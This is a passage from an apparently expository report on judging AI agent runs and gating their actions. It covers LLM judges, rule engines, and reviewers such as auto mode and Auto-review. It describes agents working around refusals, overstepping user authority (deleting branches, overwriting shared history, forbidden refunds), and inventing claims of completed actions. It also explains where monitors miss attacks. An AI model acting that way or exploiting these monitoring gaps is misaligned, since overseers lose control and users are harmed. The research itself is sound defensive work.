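| Did the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
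| Did the step complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility and progress are more subjective, but that can only be part of the explanation, because two people working independently still agreed well on both. The judge overestimated what was possible, labeling subgoals infeasible in 5.1% of cases, compared with 15.3% for the annotators. An operator who relied on it would blame the agent for failing at impossible tasks. To rank agents, Wang and colleagues used the judge for completion but kept the human labels for feasibility.

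Cheaper judges were only a little less accurate on completion. Judging all 305 tasks cost about $250 with GPT-5.6 Sol and about $15 with GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of the three models tested. Luna still agreed with the annotators on 91.2% of subgoals.

A judge can look for evidence that is missing from the trace. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach, called agent-as-a-judge, on 516 runs from 155 tasks in web search, file and database work, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to recreate the state it had left behind. The judge could then open the files or query the database instead of relying on the trace.

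The scores below are F1, which combines precision (the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of actual positives it finds):

| Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.0 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | not tested |

Tools added about 13 points for both models. DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools beat every judge without them, but GPT-5 mini with tools still scored below Gemini 3 Pro, so access to the environment did not fully make up for a weaker model. Allowing more rounds of tool use also helped. More reasoning did not reliably help, as GPT-5 mini scored 76.0 at medium effort and 73.8 at high.

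These scores are less impressive than they look. If half the runs in a set succeeded, a judge that calls every run a success has 50% precision and 100% recall, which gives an F1 of 67. Shi and colleagues describe their file and database runs as balanced between successes and failures. On those runs, GPT-5 without tools scored 59 and 63, and the best judge, DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools, scored about 73 on both. If F1 counts success as the positive class, GPT-5 did worse than it would have by calling every run a success, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did only about six points better than that baseline.

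Earlier results for agent-as-a-judge were much better. Yu reports that in the original test of 55 software development tasks, the judge differed from the majority of human reviewers in 0.3% of decisions, while an ordinary LLM judge differed in 31%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from AJ-Bench, but AJ-Bench covers more kinds of work, so its results are a better guide to what a company should expect from a judge on a new task.

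### Was a rule broken?

A judge that flags many faulty runs may also flag many correct ones. To measure the two separately, Mohammadi built a simulated support desk that handles refunds. A script completes each task correctly: it verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, pays the refund or passes the case to a person, and replies. A second program makes one change to a correct run, such as deleting the eligibility check, and replays the changed run so that the tool results are genuine. The tools allow the changed run, as a real payment system might.

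The test set has 400 runs, 100 correct and 50 with each of six faults. The program that made each fault recorded what it was and where it occurred, so nobody has to label the runs. Two judges scored the runs in August 2026, both using Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model with 14 billion parameters. One judge read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. The other read every step and had instructions to check each one against the rules.

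To compare the judges, Mohammadi uses paired discrimination:

*paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged*

Suppose the shop copies ten correct refund runs and makes each copy faulty by deleting the identity check, leaving the replies unchanged. A judge that reads only the replies flags six of the faulty copies, so its recall is 60%. It also flags the six matching originals, because their replies are identical, so its paired discrimination is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. A second judge reads the steps and flags nine copies and one original, which gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A perfect judge scores 1.

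Here are the results, with paired discrimination in brackets. The last column is for an ordinary program that enforces eight rules, without a language model:

| Injected fault | Does the reply change? | Reply-only judge | Step-checking judge | Rule program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order again instead of reading the refund policy | No | 34% (0) | 100% (1.00) | 0% |
| Requested the policy for an invented product | No | 34% (0) | 100% (1.00) | 100% |
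| Refunded without checking eligibility | No | 74% (0) | 100% (1.00) | 100% |
| Refunded the full price despite a restocking fee | No | 76% (0) | 100% (1.00) | 100% |
| Stopped before refunding or passing the case on | Yes | 100% (0.66) | 96% (0.96) | 100% |
| Added an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% (0.16) | 18% (0.18) | 0% |
| None (correct runs) | | 33% | 0% | 0% |

The reply-only judge could not detect the first four faults, because they never reached the text it read. Its recall on them ranged from 34% to 76% only because it flagged some kinds of reply more often than others. For example, it flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, so any fault that occurs mainly in refund cases appears to have high recall. Its prompt included an explicit instruction not to treat the missing steps as evidence of a failure.

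The step-checking judge separated all 200 of those faulty runs from the clean ones. It raised no false alarms on the 100 clean runs, but a sample that small is statistically compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to 3.6%, which matters when most runs are correct. If 50 of 1,000 live runs were faulty, the judge would catch about 43 of them. At a false alarm rate of 3.6%, it would also flag 34 correct runs, so only about 55% of its flags would be right, compared with 9% for the reply-only judge.

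The two judges had different instructions and read different material, so in October Mohammadi tested the two factors separately. A judge that read every step but was told to judge only the reply reached a paired discrimination of 0.69 on the four faults that leave the reply unchanged. It caught every refund paid without a check or for the wrong amount, but only 32 of 50 requests for an invented product's policy and 6 of 50 repeated lookups. A judge had to read the steps to detect any of these faults, and the instruction to check each step raised detection of the less obvious ones to 100%.

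The October runs also allowed an unplanned comparison, because Mohammadi had updated the software that runs the model. With the same model and effectively the same prompt, the reply-only judge gave the same decision as before on only 289 of the 400 runs. Its recall on the four faults dropped to between 20% and 26%, but its ability to detect them stayed at zero, so tracking only recall would have been misleading.

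The Llama 3.1 8B judge flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every correct one. This gave it a recall of 99% and, because three quarters of the runs were faulty, an F1 of 85. Taking a majority vote of three answers from the 14B judge tripled the cost without a measurable gain. The three answers mostly shared the same mistakes. For 32 of the 42 invented promises that the vote missed, none of the three had flagged the run.

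The step-checking judge's near-perfect results also came from artificial faults. Mohammadi then ran Qwen2.5 14B as the agent on 60 tasks. The rule program found 13 faulty runs, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of these, compared with 44 of 50 injected early stops in the same October session. In the seven runs it passed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that read like a resolution, which never happened in the runs with injected faults. Thirteen runs are too few for a reliable rate, and the agent and judge were the same small model. Still, a company that tests its judge with injected faults should also test it on real ones.

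### Which step caused the failure?

In 2025, the best model scored about 11% on TRAIL, a benchmark for finding errors in agent traces, according to Pakhomov and Nijkamp. That result predates most of the models in this section, so it doesn't show the current limit. Pisupati and colleagues cite a finding from TRAIL that annotating one run on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, takes a person about two hours.

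Finding the faulty step can be easy when a run is short and has one obvious fault. In Mohammadi's test, five faults consist of something the agent did, and whenever the step-checking judge detected one of these, it identified the exact step. Those test runs have about six steps, but real runs can have dozens, and an agent may recover from one error and then fail because of another.

Phan and colleagues compared LiteTrajEval with AgentRx, an earlier system that makes several model calls per run. They used 44 failed runs in the style of Magentic-One, a general-purpose system of several agents, and 29 failed retail runs from τ-bench. Human annotators had marked where each failure occurred. Both systems used GPT-5 mini:

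| Measure | AgentRx | LiteTrajEval |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which it named any faulty step, Magentic-One | 98% | 98% |
| Runs in which it named any faulty step, retail | 86% | 90% |
| Marked failures it located within three steps, Magentic-One | 45% | 83% |
| Marked failures it located within three steps, retail | 59% | 82% |
| Cost of all 73 runs | $2.46 | $0.42 |
| Time for all 73 runs | 4 h 27 min | 31 min |

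The location figures cover only runs in which the system named a step. With DeepSeek-V4 Flash as the judge, the cost dropped to 11 cents, and LiteTrajEval still located 73% and 78% of the failures.

The savings are better supported than the gain in accuracy. The "within three steps" measure accepts any step in a seven-step window around a single marked step, and it doesn't penalize extra candidates. In one retail run, the customer wanted to cancel a garden hose and the agent cancelled her whole order at step 33. LiteTrajEval named steps 31, 33 and 35, while AgentRx named only step 11, where the agent had broken a rule against replying and calling a tool in the same message. LiteTrajEval's answer is more useful here, but listing three steps also gave it more chances to match. Phan and colleagues ran AgentRx themselves in a low-cost configuration, which may not reflect its best performance.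 Every test run had failed, so the experiment doesn't measure how often LiteTrajEval would report a failure in a successful run.

Without a language model, the text patterns in their experiment found a problem in only 57% of the Magentic-One runs and 31% of the retail runs. They missed the cancellation of the whole order, for example, because every tool call worked and so no output contained an error message.

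Pisupati and colleagues approached the question from the other side, by having people check the errors that judges reported. They ran open models on τ-bench's retail tasks and on data science tasks, and had judges assess every step. Three data scientists, each with more than ten years' experience, then reviewed 1,131 flags. For each one they decided whether both the location and the explanation were right, only the location was right, or the judge should not have flagged the step. Pooled across the two sets of tasks, the published counts work out as follows:

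| Judge | Flags | Right location | Right location and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 248 | 87% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, high reasoning | 430 | 84% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, low reasoning | 453 | 59% | 35% |

The figures in the paper's own summary are slightly higher, at about 88% for location and 65% for reasoning with the strongest judge. By either set of figures, a developer who trusts the explanation of a flag will be misled more than a third of the time. More reasoning made a large difference to GPT-OSS 120B but did little for the tool-using judges in AJ-Bench.

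The reviewers checked only what the judges had flagged, so the table doesn't directly measure missed errors. But GPT-OSS 120B with high reasoning found and correctly explained 250 errors, compared with 148 for Qwen3 235B. Qwen3 must therefore have missed many errors that the other judge found, even though the two look equally good by the percentages.

A judge can detect a fault but misidentify its type. Mohammadi's step-checking judge detected 257 of the 300 injected faults but gave the wrong type for 74 of them. Some of those labels were defensible, because a run that stops early and then claims success fits two categories. Still, a team that uses such labels to chart its most common failures could end up fixing the wrong thing.

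### Known biases

The best-documented bias is a preference for length. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) padded good text answers with repeated sentences, so the longer version was always worse. In a small sample, the judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5 7B, preferred the padded answer in 3 of 40 English comparisons (7.5%) and 10 of 40 Hindi ones (25%). *BabelJudge* also presented each pair of answers in both orders. In Swahili, the verdict stayed the same for fewer than half of the pairs. A team that compares two versions of an agent side by side should therefore run every comparison in both orders and discard or average the verdicts that change.

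KC expects judges of agent runs to show the same preference for length, and to overlook wrong arguments in tool calls and calls to tools that don't exist. The software includes tests for all three weaknesses, but the paper reports no results from them. Mohammadi's experiment offers some evidence on wrong arguments. The step-checking judge caught every refund for the wrong amount and every request for an invented product's policy. But the policy requests had failed with an error message, which made them easier to notice than, say, a successful refund to the wrong customer.

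Judges also tend to accept the agent's own account of what it did. One of the invented promises in Mohammadi's test was "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order," although no tool result mentioned a subscription. The step-checking judge checked all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and reported a clean run with a confidence of 0.92. It caught a promised voucher in all eight cases but caught the other three promises only once in 42 cases. In 11 of the 41 misses, it discussed the invented sentence and accepted it.

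The judge's rubric already included the rule that the reply may assert only what the tool results support, so a written rule wasn't enough. A stronger model may do better. A separate check that lists each claim in the reply and looks for the tool result that supports it might be a more direct remedy, but Mohammadi did not test one. For claims about the outside world, the judge also needs access to the environment, as in AJ-Bench. If the reply says that a courier will come tomorrow, the judge can confirm this only by checking the courier booking system.

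A model used as a judge might also favour runs by models from its own family. Pisupati and colleagues tested for this and found no significant effect. In OSWorld-Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol as judge ranked four other models above itself, which Wang and colleagues find reassuring. The ranking doesn't rule out bias, because the judge could have inflated its own score and still finished fifth. Using a judge from a different family is an easy way to avoid this possible bias.

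### Checking a judge against people

Before relying on a judge, a team should have people label a sample of runs and compare their labels with the judge's verdicts. Raw agreement is a poor measure when violations are rare. If 5% of runs break a rule, a judge that passes every run agrees with a perfect reviewer 95% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

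Suppose a reviewer and a judge each flag 20 of 200 refund runs, and 10 of the flagged runs are the same. They agree on those 10 and on the 170 that neither flagged, or 90% of the runs. By chance, both would flag a run 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would pass it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A judge that passes every run gets a kappa of 0.

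Kappa counts the judge's misses and false alarms alike, so a team should also look at the rate of each. For the shop, a missed $900 refund costs more than an unnecessary review. The team can also use these rates to correct an estimate of how often the agent breaks the rules, but not to correct an individual verdict.

No judge can be accurate against labels that contradict each other, so the human labels need checking first. In OSWorld-Pro, each reviewer labelled a run before seeing the annotator's labels, and kappa between reviewer and annotator was between 0.85 and 0.99, depending on the question. Pisupati and colleagues had all three reviewers label the same 15 runs and measured a Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic that works for more than two people, of 0.78. If two reviewers applying the shop's four rules can't agree, the rules probably need clearer wording.

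Existing pass or fail results can be wrong, so they are not a safe substitute for labels. Pisupati and colleagues found a data science task that failed an agent for rounding prices to two decimals, although the instructions did not forbid it. Shi and colleagues manually inspected every office software run because the benchmark's scripts could mislabel runs.

A good sample for human review includes runs that the judge passed as well as runs that it flagged. Reviewing only flagged runs saves time, but it measures false alarms and can't reveal what the judge missed. Review takes about 20 minutes per retail run in Counsel and 5 to 20 hours per task in OSWorld-Pro. The sample also includes some correct runs with deliberately injected faults, each kept alongside its original so that the team can calculate paired discrimination. The team should repeat the check after any change to the judge's model,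 its prompt or the software that runs it.

### Where code should replace the judge

Code is a better scorer than a language model when a rule refers only to tool names, order, amounts and recorded results. Mohammadi's rule program caught every case of four faults, with no false alarms on the scripted correct runs and at no cost per run. The step-checking judge matched it on three of those faults and did slightly worse on the fourth.

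Code also misses violations, as the two zeros in the rule program's column show. None of its eight rules required the agent to read the refund policy, so it missed all 50 runs in which the agent didn't. Mohammadi then wrote a ninth rule requiring the exact order of calls in the scripted runs, which caught all 50 without flagging any correct runs. But when a model drove the agent, the same rule also flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the other eight had passed, mostly because the agent handed a case to a person more than once or did so without checking eligibility. Whether those are violations depends on what the operator meant by the procedure, so a team has to test a rule on real runs to find out whether it matches that intent.

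A judge is the better choice when the answer depends on the meaning of free text. For example, a customer could use many different phrases to agree to pay with her gift card. Even then, code can do some of the checking. The judge can extract the amount the agent promised in its reply, and a program can compare it with the payments table. The judge may extract the wrong amount, but a person can check it in seconds against one sentence of the reply.

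A language model judge that agrees well with the team's own reviewers is good enough to score thousands of runs on overall quality, such as clarity, but its verdict on a single run is weaker evidence. If a flag could lead to a customer losing a refund or an employee facing an accusation, a person should read the trace first and treat the judge's explanation as a suggestion about where to start.

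## How actions are stopped before they happen

Suppose the refund agent skips the manager and proposes to pay $260 for the espresso machine straight away. A gate would handle this call in five steps:

1. It intercepts the call. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, do this by altering the software library through which an agent reaches its model. When the model outputs a tool call, the library sends it to the gate and suspends the agent.
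2. It gathers the facts that its rules need. For this refund, they might include the amount, the user's role and any approval earlier in the run.
3. It allows the call, refuses it or holds it for a person.
4. It returns the decision to the agent, with a reason such as "refunds above $200 need a manager's approval".
5. It logs the call, the decision and the reason. AEGIS signs each log entry and includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so anyone who edits an old entry breaks the chain.

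These steps can be fast. Over 1,000 calls on a local server, AEGIS added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes at least a second to respond.

The wording of a refusal matters because the agent may look for another way to do the same thing, like the airline agent that turned to a gift card. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a gate for Codex that returns its reasons and tells the agent not to seek the same outcome by a workaround. The agent must find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. Codex reports gate timeouts separately so that the agent doesn't take them as proof that the action was unsafe.

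A held call also needs a time limit. AEGIS checks for a reviewer's answer every two seconds and stops checking after five minutes. In the espresso machine run, the manager took 20 minutes to answer, so the shop would need a longer limit.

### Rules on a single call

The simplest gates check one call at a time. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a commercial gateway that sits between the agent and its tools and checks each request against rules on the user's identity and the tool's inputs. The rules are outside the agent's code, so a customer who persuades the model to issue a $900 refund does not change the refund limit. AWS logs every decision.

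Operators write these rules in Cedar, an open-source language for access control. Cedar refuses by default. A request succeeds only if at least one `permit` rule matches it and no `forbid` rule does. With shortened names, the shop's refund limit could look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount <= 200 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay_refund", resource)
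when { context.input.currency != "USD" };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, and these two rules apply to every principal. The gate refuses the $260 refund because no `permit` rule covers it. A refund of 150 euros matches both rules, and the gate refuses it because `forbid` overrides `permit`. If a colleague later adds a `permit` rule that lets supervisors refund up to $500, the currency restriction will still apply to them.

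The gate enforces only half of rule 1, because it also refuses a $260 refund that the manager has approved. It has no access to her approval, which is neither part of the user's identity nor an input to the payment tool. Adding an approval number to the inputs would not be enough, because the model fills in the inputs and could make up a number. A better solution is a separate tool for large refunds that looks up the approval in the shop's records before paying.

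AWS can also turn a plain English description into Cedar rules, then use automated reasoning to find rules that allow too much, allow too little or can never apply. This would catch a limit that blocks every refund, but it can't determine whether the shop meant "below $200" or "at most $200". Such translation errors may be common. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Cedar rules are usually simpler than plans, so these figures don't estimate the accuracy of AWS's product. The shop should still test its new rule on refunds of $199, $200 and $201.

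AEGIS also examines each call separately, but mainly looks for dangerous content. It extracts all the text from a call's arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, and compares it with 22 patterns for known attacks and leaks of personal data. Operators can add their own rules. In tests, AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks, but also 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were ordinary database queries that contained an "OR" condition.

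Yuan and colleagues built the 48 attacks from documented techniques, which pattern matching detects best, so the perfect score is little evidence of how well it would detect new attacks. Patterns can also be fragile. One of their sample rules, meant to stop an agent from changing a database, searches for words such as DELETE and UPDATE in capital letters. Databases also accept these commands in lower case, so the rule as printed would miss `delete`. It would also block a harmless query that reads a column called LAST_UPDATE.

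### Rules that depend on history

Rule 2 requires an identity check before the agent opens an order, so a gate has to know what happened earlier in the run. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a gate called Agent-C for rules of this kind. Adapted to the shop's tools, their rule for identity checks would be:

```
before(
  open_order(order_id = o), True,
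  v: verify_customer(email = .*),
  output(v) != "no match" && state(owner(o)) == output(v)
)
```

Before the agent opens order `o`, it must have called the verification tool, and that call must have succeeded and identified the customer who owns the order. The gate reads the owner from the shop's database, so an agent can't verify one customer and then open another's order. `True` means the rule applies to every order. A similar rule for refunds could replace `True` with `amount > 200` and require an earlier approval for the same order, which would cover rule 1.

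Agent-C keeps a record of the run's tool calls and their results. When the model proposes another call, Agent-C adds it to the record provisionally and translates both the record and the rules into a logical formula. A solver, a program that determines whether a formula can be true, then answers the question:

*Is there any way to continue and finish this run that obeys every rule?*

Agent-C blocks the agent from opening an order without an identity check, because the agent can't go back and do the check first. It allows a refund that has no confirmation email yet, since the agent can still send one. Agent-C therefore checks again for missing calls when the agent tries to finish, and ends the run with an error if the email was never sent.

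When Agent-C refuses a call, it makes the model try again. With an open model, Agent-C can discard just the text of that call and generate a different one. Commercial providers don't expose enough of the model for this, so Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt. If the model keeps failing, Agent-C gives it an error message.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench. Compliance with the rules on tool use rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, and the agents completed slightly more tasks. The researchers also wrote 34 tasks in which a customer tries to make the agent break a rule, and Agent-C prevented the harmful actions in all of them.

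In one retail test, a customer demanded a refund to his PayPal account for an order paid by card. With no gate in place, Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply, although its prompt explicitly limited refunds to the original payment method or a gift card. In another task, DynaGuard, a competing gate that uses a language model to apply a written policy, wrongly let an agent open a customer's order before checking who she was.

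Agent-C's 100% result follows from its design, which blocks every call that breaks a written rule. The result doesn't show that the rules express what the operator intended. Agent-C also assumes that nothing else changes the data while it checks a call. In a real shop, an employee could cancel an order after Agent-C's check but before the agent issues the refund.

These gates rely on knowing what each tool does, which is much harder for a shell command because it can start a program that reads, copies and sends files. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system before deciding whether to allow it. It monitors the program's requests to the operating system and holds its network traffic. It reduces this activity to eleven kinds of action, such as copying or uploading a file, and checks them against the policy. If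 the policy allows all of them, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the traffic; otherwise, it discards both.

Tether attaches sensitivity labels to files and updates them as data moves. Suppose an agent does the following:

1. It uploads a harmless status report to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Tether allows this.
2. It copies the company's confidential inventory into the report. Tether allows this too, but labels the report as sensitive.
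3. It repeats the first command exactly. Tether refuses.

A gate that checks only the command can't distinguish step 3 from step 1. Copying the inventory through several temporary files wouldn't help the agent, because every copy keeps the label.

Tether can't track data inside a program, so it treats anything a program writes as if it may contain anything the program has read. This catches hidden copies but also blocks some harmless actions. For example, an agent that searches the whole disk for a word will also read the secret files, and Tether may then refuse its later actions.

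Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs by coding agents through Tether, which blocked all 344 runs that contained an attack and 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). In 50 of those 74, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to, which an operator might well want to know about.

Both results overstate how well Tether works. The test included only runs in which Tether could model every action, which excluded those with background processes or database queries. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy by trying it on runs from the same benchmarks. They estimate that 28% of the runs in one benchmark and 22% in the other would require a language model to examine the content. For example, an agent can write a malicious change into a file it is allowed to edit without moving any data it shouldn't.

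AWS is also adding history to Cedar. According to Sistla and colleagues, a 2026 extension called Dogwood lets Cedar rules refer to earlier tool calls but, unlike Tether, doesn't label files.

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that combines fixed rules with a language model. For each proposed call, the model fills in entries on a short form, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. Ordinary code fills in other entries, including whether the user still has to approve something from an earlier step, and then applies the rules. The same form always gets the same decision, but the decision may be wrong if the model fills in the form incorrectly.

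### Language models as reviewers

Some decisions depend on what the user meant. A programmer who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (unused lines of work in a code project) may or may not want it to delete the copies on the company's shared server. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives this as an example of a request that led an agent to delete too much. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and its auto mode replaces most requests for human approval with a decision by a second model.

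Many actions never reach that model. Auto mode lets the agent read and search files freely and edit files inside the project, where the programmer can review the changes through version control. Users can write rules to allow other actions, but auto mode suspends rules so broad that they would let almost any code run. Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to the model for review.

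The review has two stages. In the first, the model outputs only a yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, the model reviews the same material in the second stage and reasons before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so Anthropic runs the slower reasoning only when there is some sign of danger.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's messages because they might contain a persuasive excuse, such as a claim that the user had already agreed. It removes tool results because prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file, usually arrives through them. In Anthropic's tests, adding both back made the reviewer worse at stopping overeager actions, in which an agent trying to help exceeds what the user authorised. Removing the user's messages as well reduced the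 misses further, but the reviewer then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

This selection would not suit the refund agent, because the manager's answer arrives as a tool result. The reviewer would see that the agent asked for approval but not whether the manager gave it.

When auto mode refuses an action, Claude Code receives the reason and tries a safer approach. After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session, it stops and asks the user for input. If no user is present, it shuts down.

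Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Stage | Ordinary actions blocked (n = 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (n = 52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (n = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the first had caught. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

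The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions. If the reviewer missed 9 of them, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they don't include overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.

A false block rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but a long run gives the reviewer many chances to make a mistake. If each check is independent, the chance of at least one false block in 200 checks is:

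*1 − (1 − 0.004)²⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55, or 55%*

False blocks probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so more runs would have none than if they occurred at random. Either way, they are common enough that a gate can't end the run every time it blocks an action.

Sistla and colleagues independently tested auto mode on the runs they had used for Tether, with the newer Claude Sonnet 5 as the reviewer. Auto mode stopped 315 of the 344 attacks (92%) and blocked something in 155 of the 1,590 harmless runs (9.7%). The 9.7% counts whole runs, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's 0.4%, which counts single actions. The rate ranged from 5.7% of runs in software engineering to 35% in system administration. Giving the reviewer Tether's policy reduced false blocks to 3.5% of runs, but also reduced the share of attacks stopped to 89%. With or without the policy, auto mode missed attacks hidden inside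 scripts.

Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the reviewer before and after these changes. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all attacks, including those Apollo had shared with Anthropic, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were deliberately hard, so the rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

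OpenAI's Auto-review considers only Codex's requests to go beyond its sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Refused, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
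| Refused, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

The reviewer refused about 1% of the requests it considered, or 0.07% of all actions. Some of the seven refusals may have been correct, so neither figure is a false block rate. In a separate sample of requests that users had approved, Auto-review also approved 99.1%. That suggests few false blocks, though users sometimes approve things they shouldn't.

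Trębacz and colleagues measured misses on synthetic cases but didn't report how many they used. Auto-review refused 90.3% of overeager actions. It refused 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection when they involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The rate fell to 90.2% when deletions and tampering were included, mostly because the reviewer rated the additional cases as too minor to block, and the researchers often agreed. These rates aren't comparable with auto mode's, because the two companies used different cases.

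Auto-review's model receives more information than auto mode's, including tool results and the agent's visible messages. It can also look up missing facts without changing anything. It could therefore read the manager's answer, but also text that an attacker had planted. OpenAI interrupts the agent after 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. A user can override a refusal for one exact action, but the reviewer checks the action again and may still refuse.

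Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test both products against 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. None of the attacks worked on three Claude models running in auto mode, while 5.8% worked on GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. However, only about 0.09% worked on Claude models with auto mode off, so the test provides almost no evidence about auto mode itself. It is more informative about Codex, where 19% of the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with neither a sandbox nor a reviewer. The two together therefore stopped more than two thirds of those attacks. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

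Anthropic and OpenAI both say that attackers or unusual situations can mislead their reviewers, and neither guarantees that a dangerous action will be stopped.

### Human approval

A person who approves each action could catch what rules and models miss, but people who see many requests stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run an action. Most of those actions are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests they consider plans more carefully.

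Many users also reduce the number of approval requests they see. By June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI allowed every command that begins with "python". Python can run almost any code, so such a rule removes most of the protection.

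Anthropic tested human approval by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode stopped 937 (89%). Combining the published counts gives the full comparison:

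| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so adding a tired human reviewer after auto mode would have helped very little.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so the design deserves scrutiny. The testers had no code or data of their own at risk and may have been less careful than they would be at work. Each saw one dangerous command, which Anthropic describes as clear, and real mistakes can be subtler. Anthropic also didn't publish a comparison of how many harmless commands the testers and auto mode refused. Without one, a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%, although auto mode's low false block rate elsewhere makes that an unlikely explanation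 for its result.

These limits make 13.6% a poor estimate of how well an engineer would guard her own company's database. They are less likely to explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%. Anthropic also found fewer serious unrequested harms under auto mode among live sessions flagged for review. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but testers who approve everything quickly may also be more likely to reach their fiftieth request.

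Human approval is more useful when requests are rare and the reviewer has time to consider them. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The shop could use a fixed rule for refunds up to $200 and send only larger ones to the manager. She would also need the order and the customer's complaint, because she can't check a request that contains only the question "Approve $260?"

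## How blocking affects the completion of tasks

A gate that blocks the unapproved $260 refund prevents a violation, but the customer still has a cracked espresso machine, and whether she gets her money depends on what the agent does next. Blocking left the success rate about the same and raised costs in some experiments, while in others it raised the success rate by ten points or more. Much of the difference comes from how each experiment defined success.

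### What agents do after a refusal

After the refusal, the refund agent can ask the manager and then pay, which is permitted. It can also repeat the same call, give up and tell the customer that no refund is possible, or pay $130 twice, which achieves the goal in another forbidden way.

Agents often repeat a call if the gate doesn't explain the refusal. *LEANGUARD* (2026) compared refusals with and without feedback. Without feedback, Qwen3.5-2B, a very small model, made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions. With feedback, it made 144 blocked calls for 104 actions. Across all five models, feedback raised the share of refused actions that the agent later carried out properly from 5.5% to 9.1%. That is still low, but some of those actions probably had no permitted version. Task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be due to chance.

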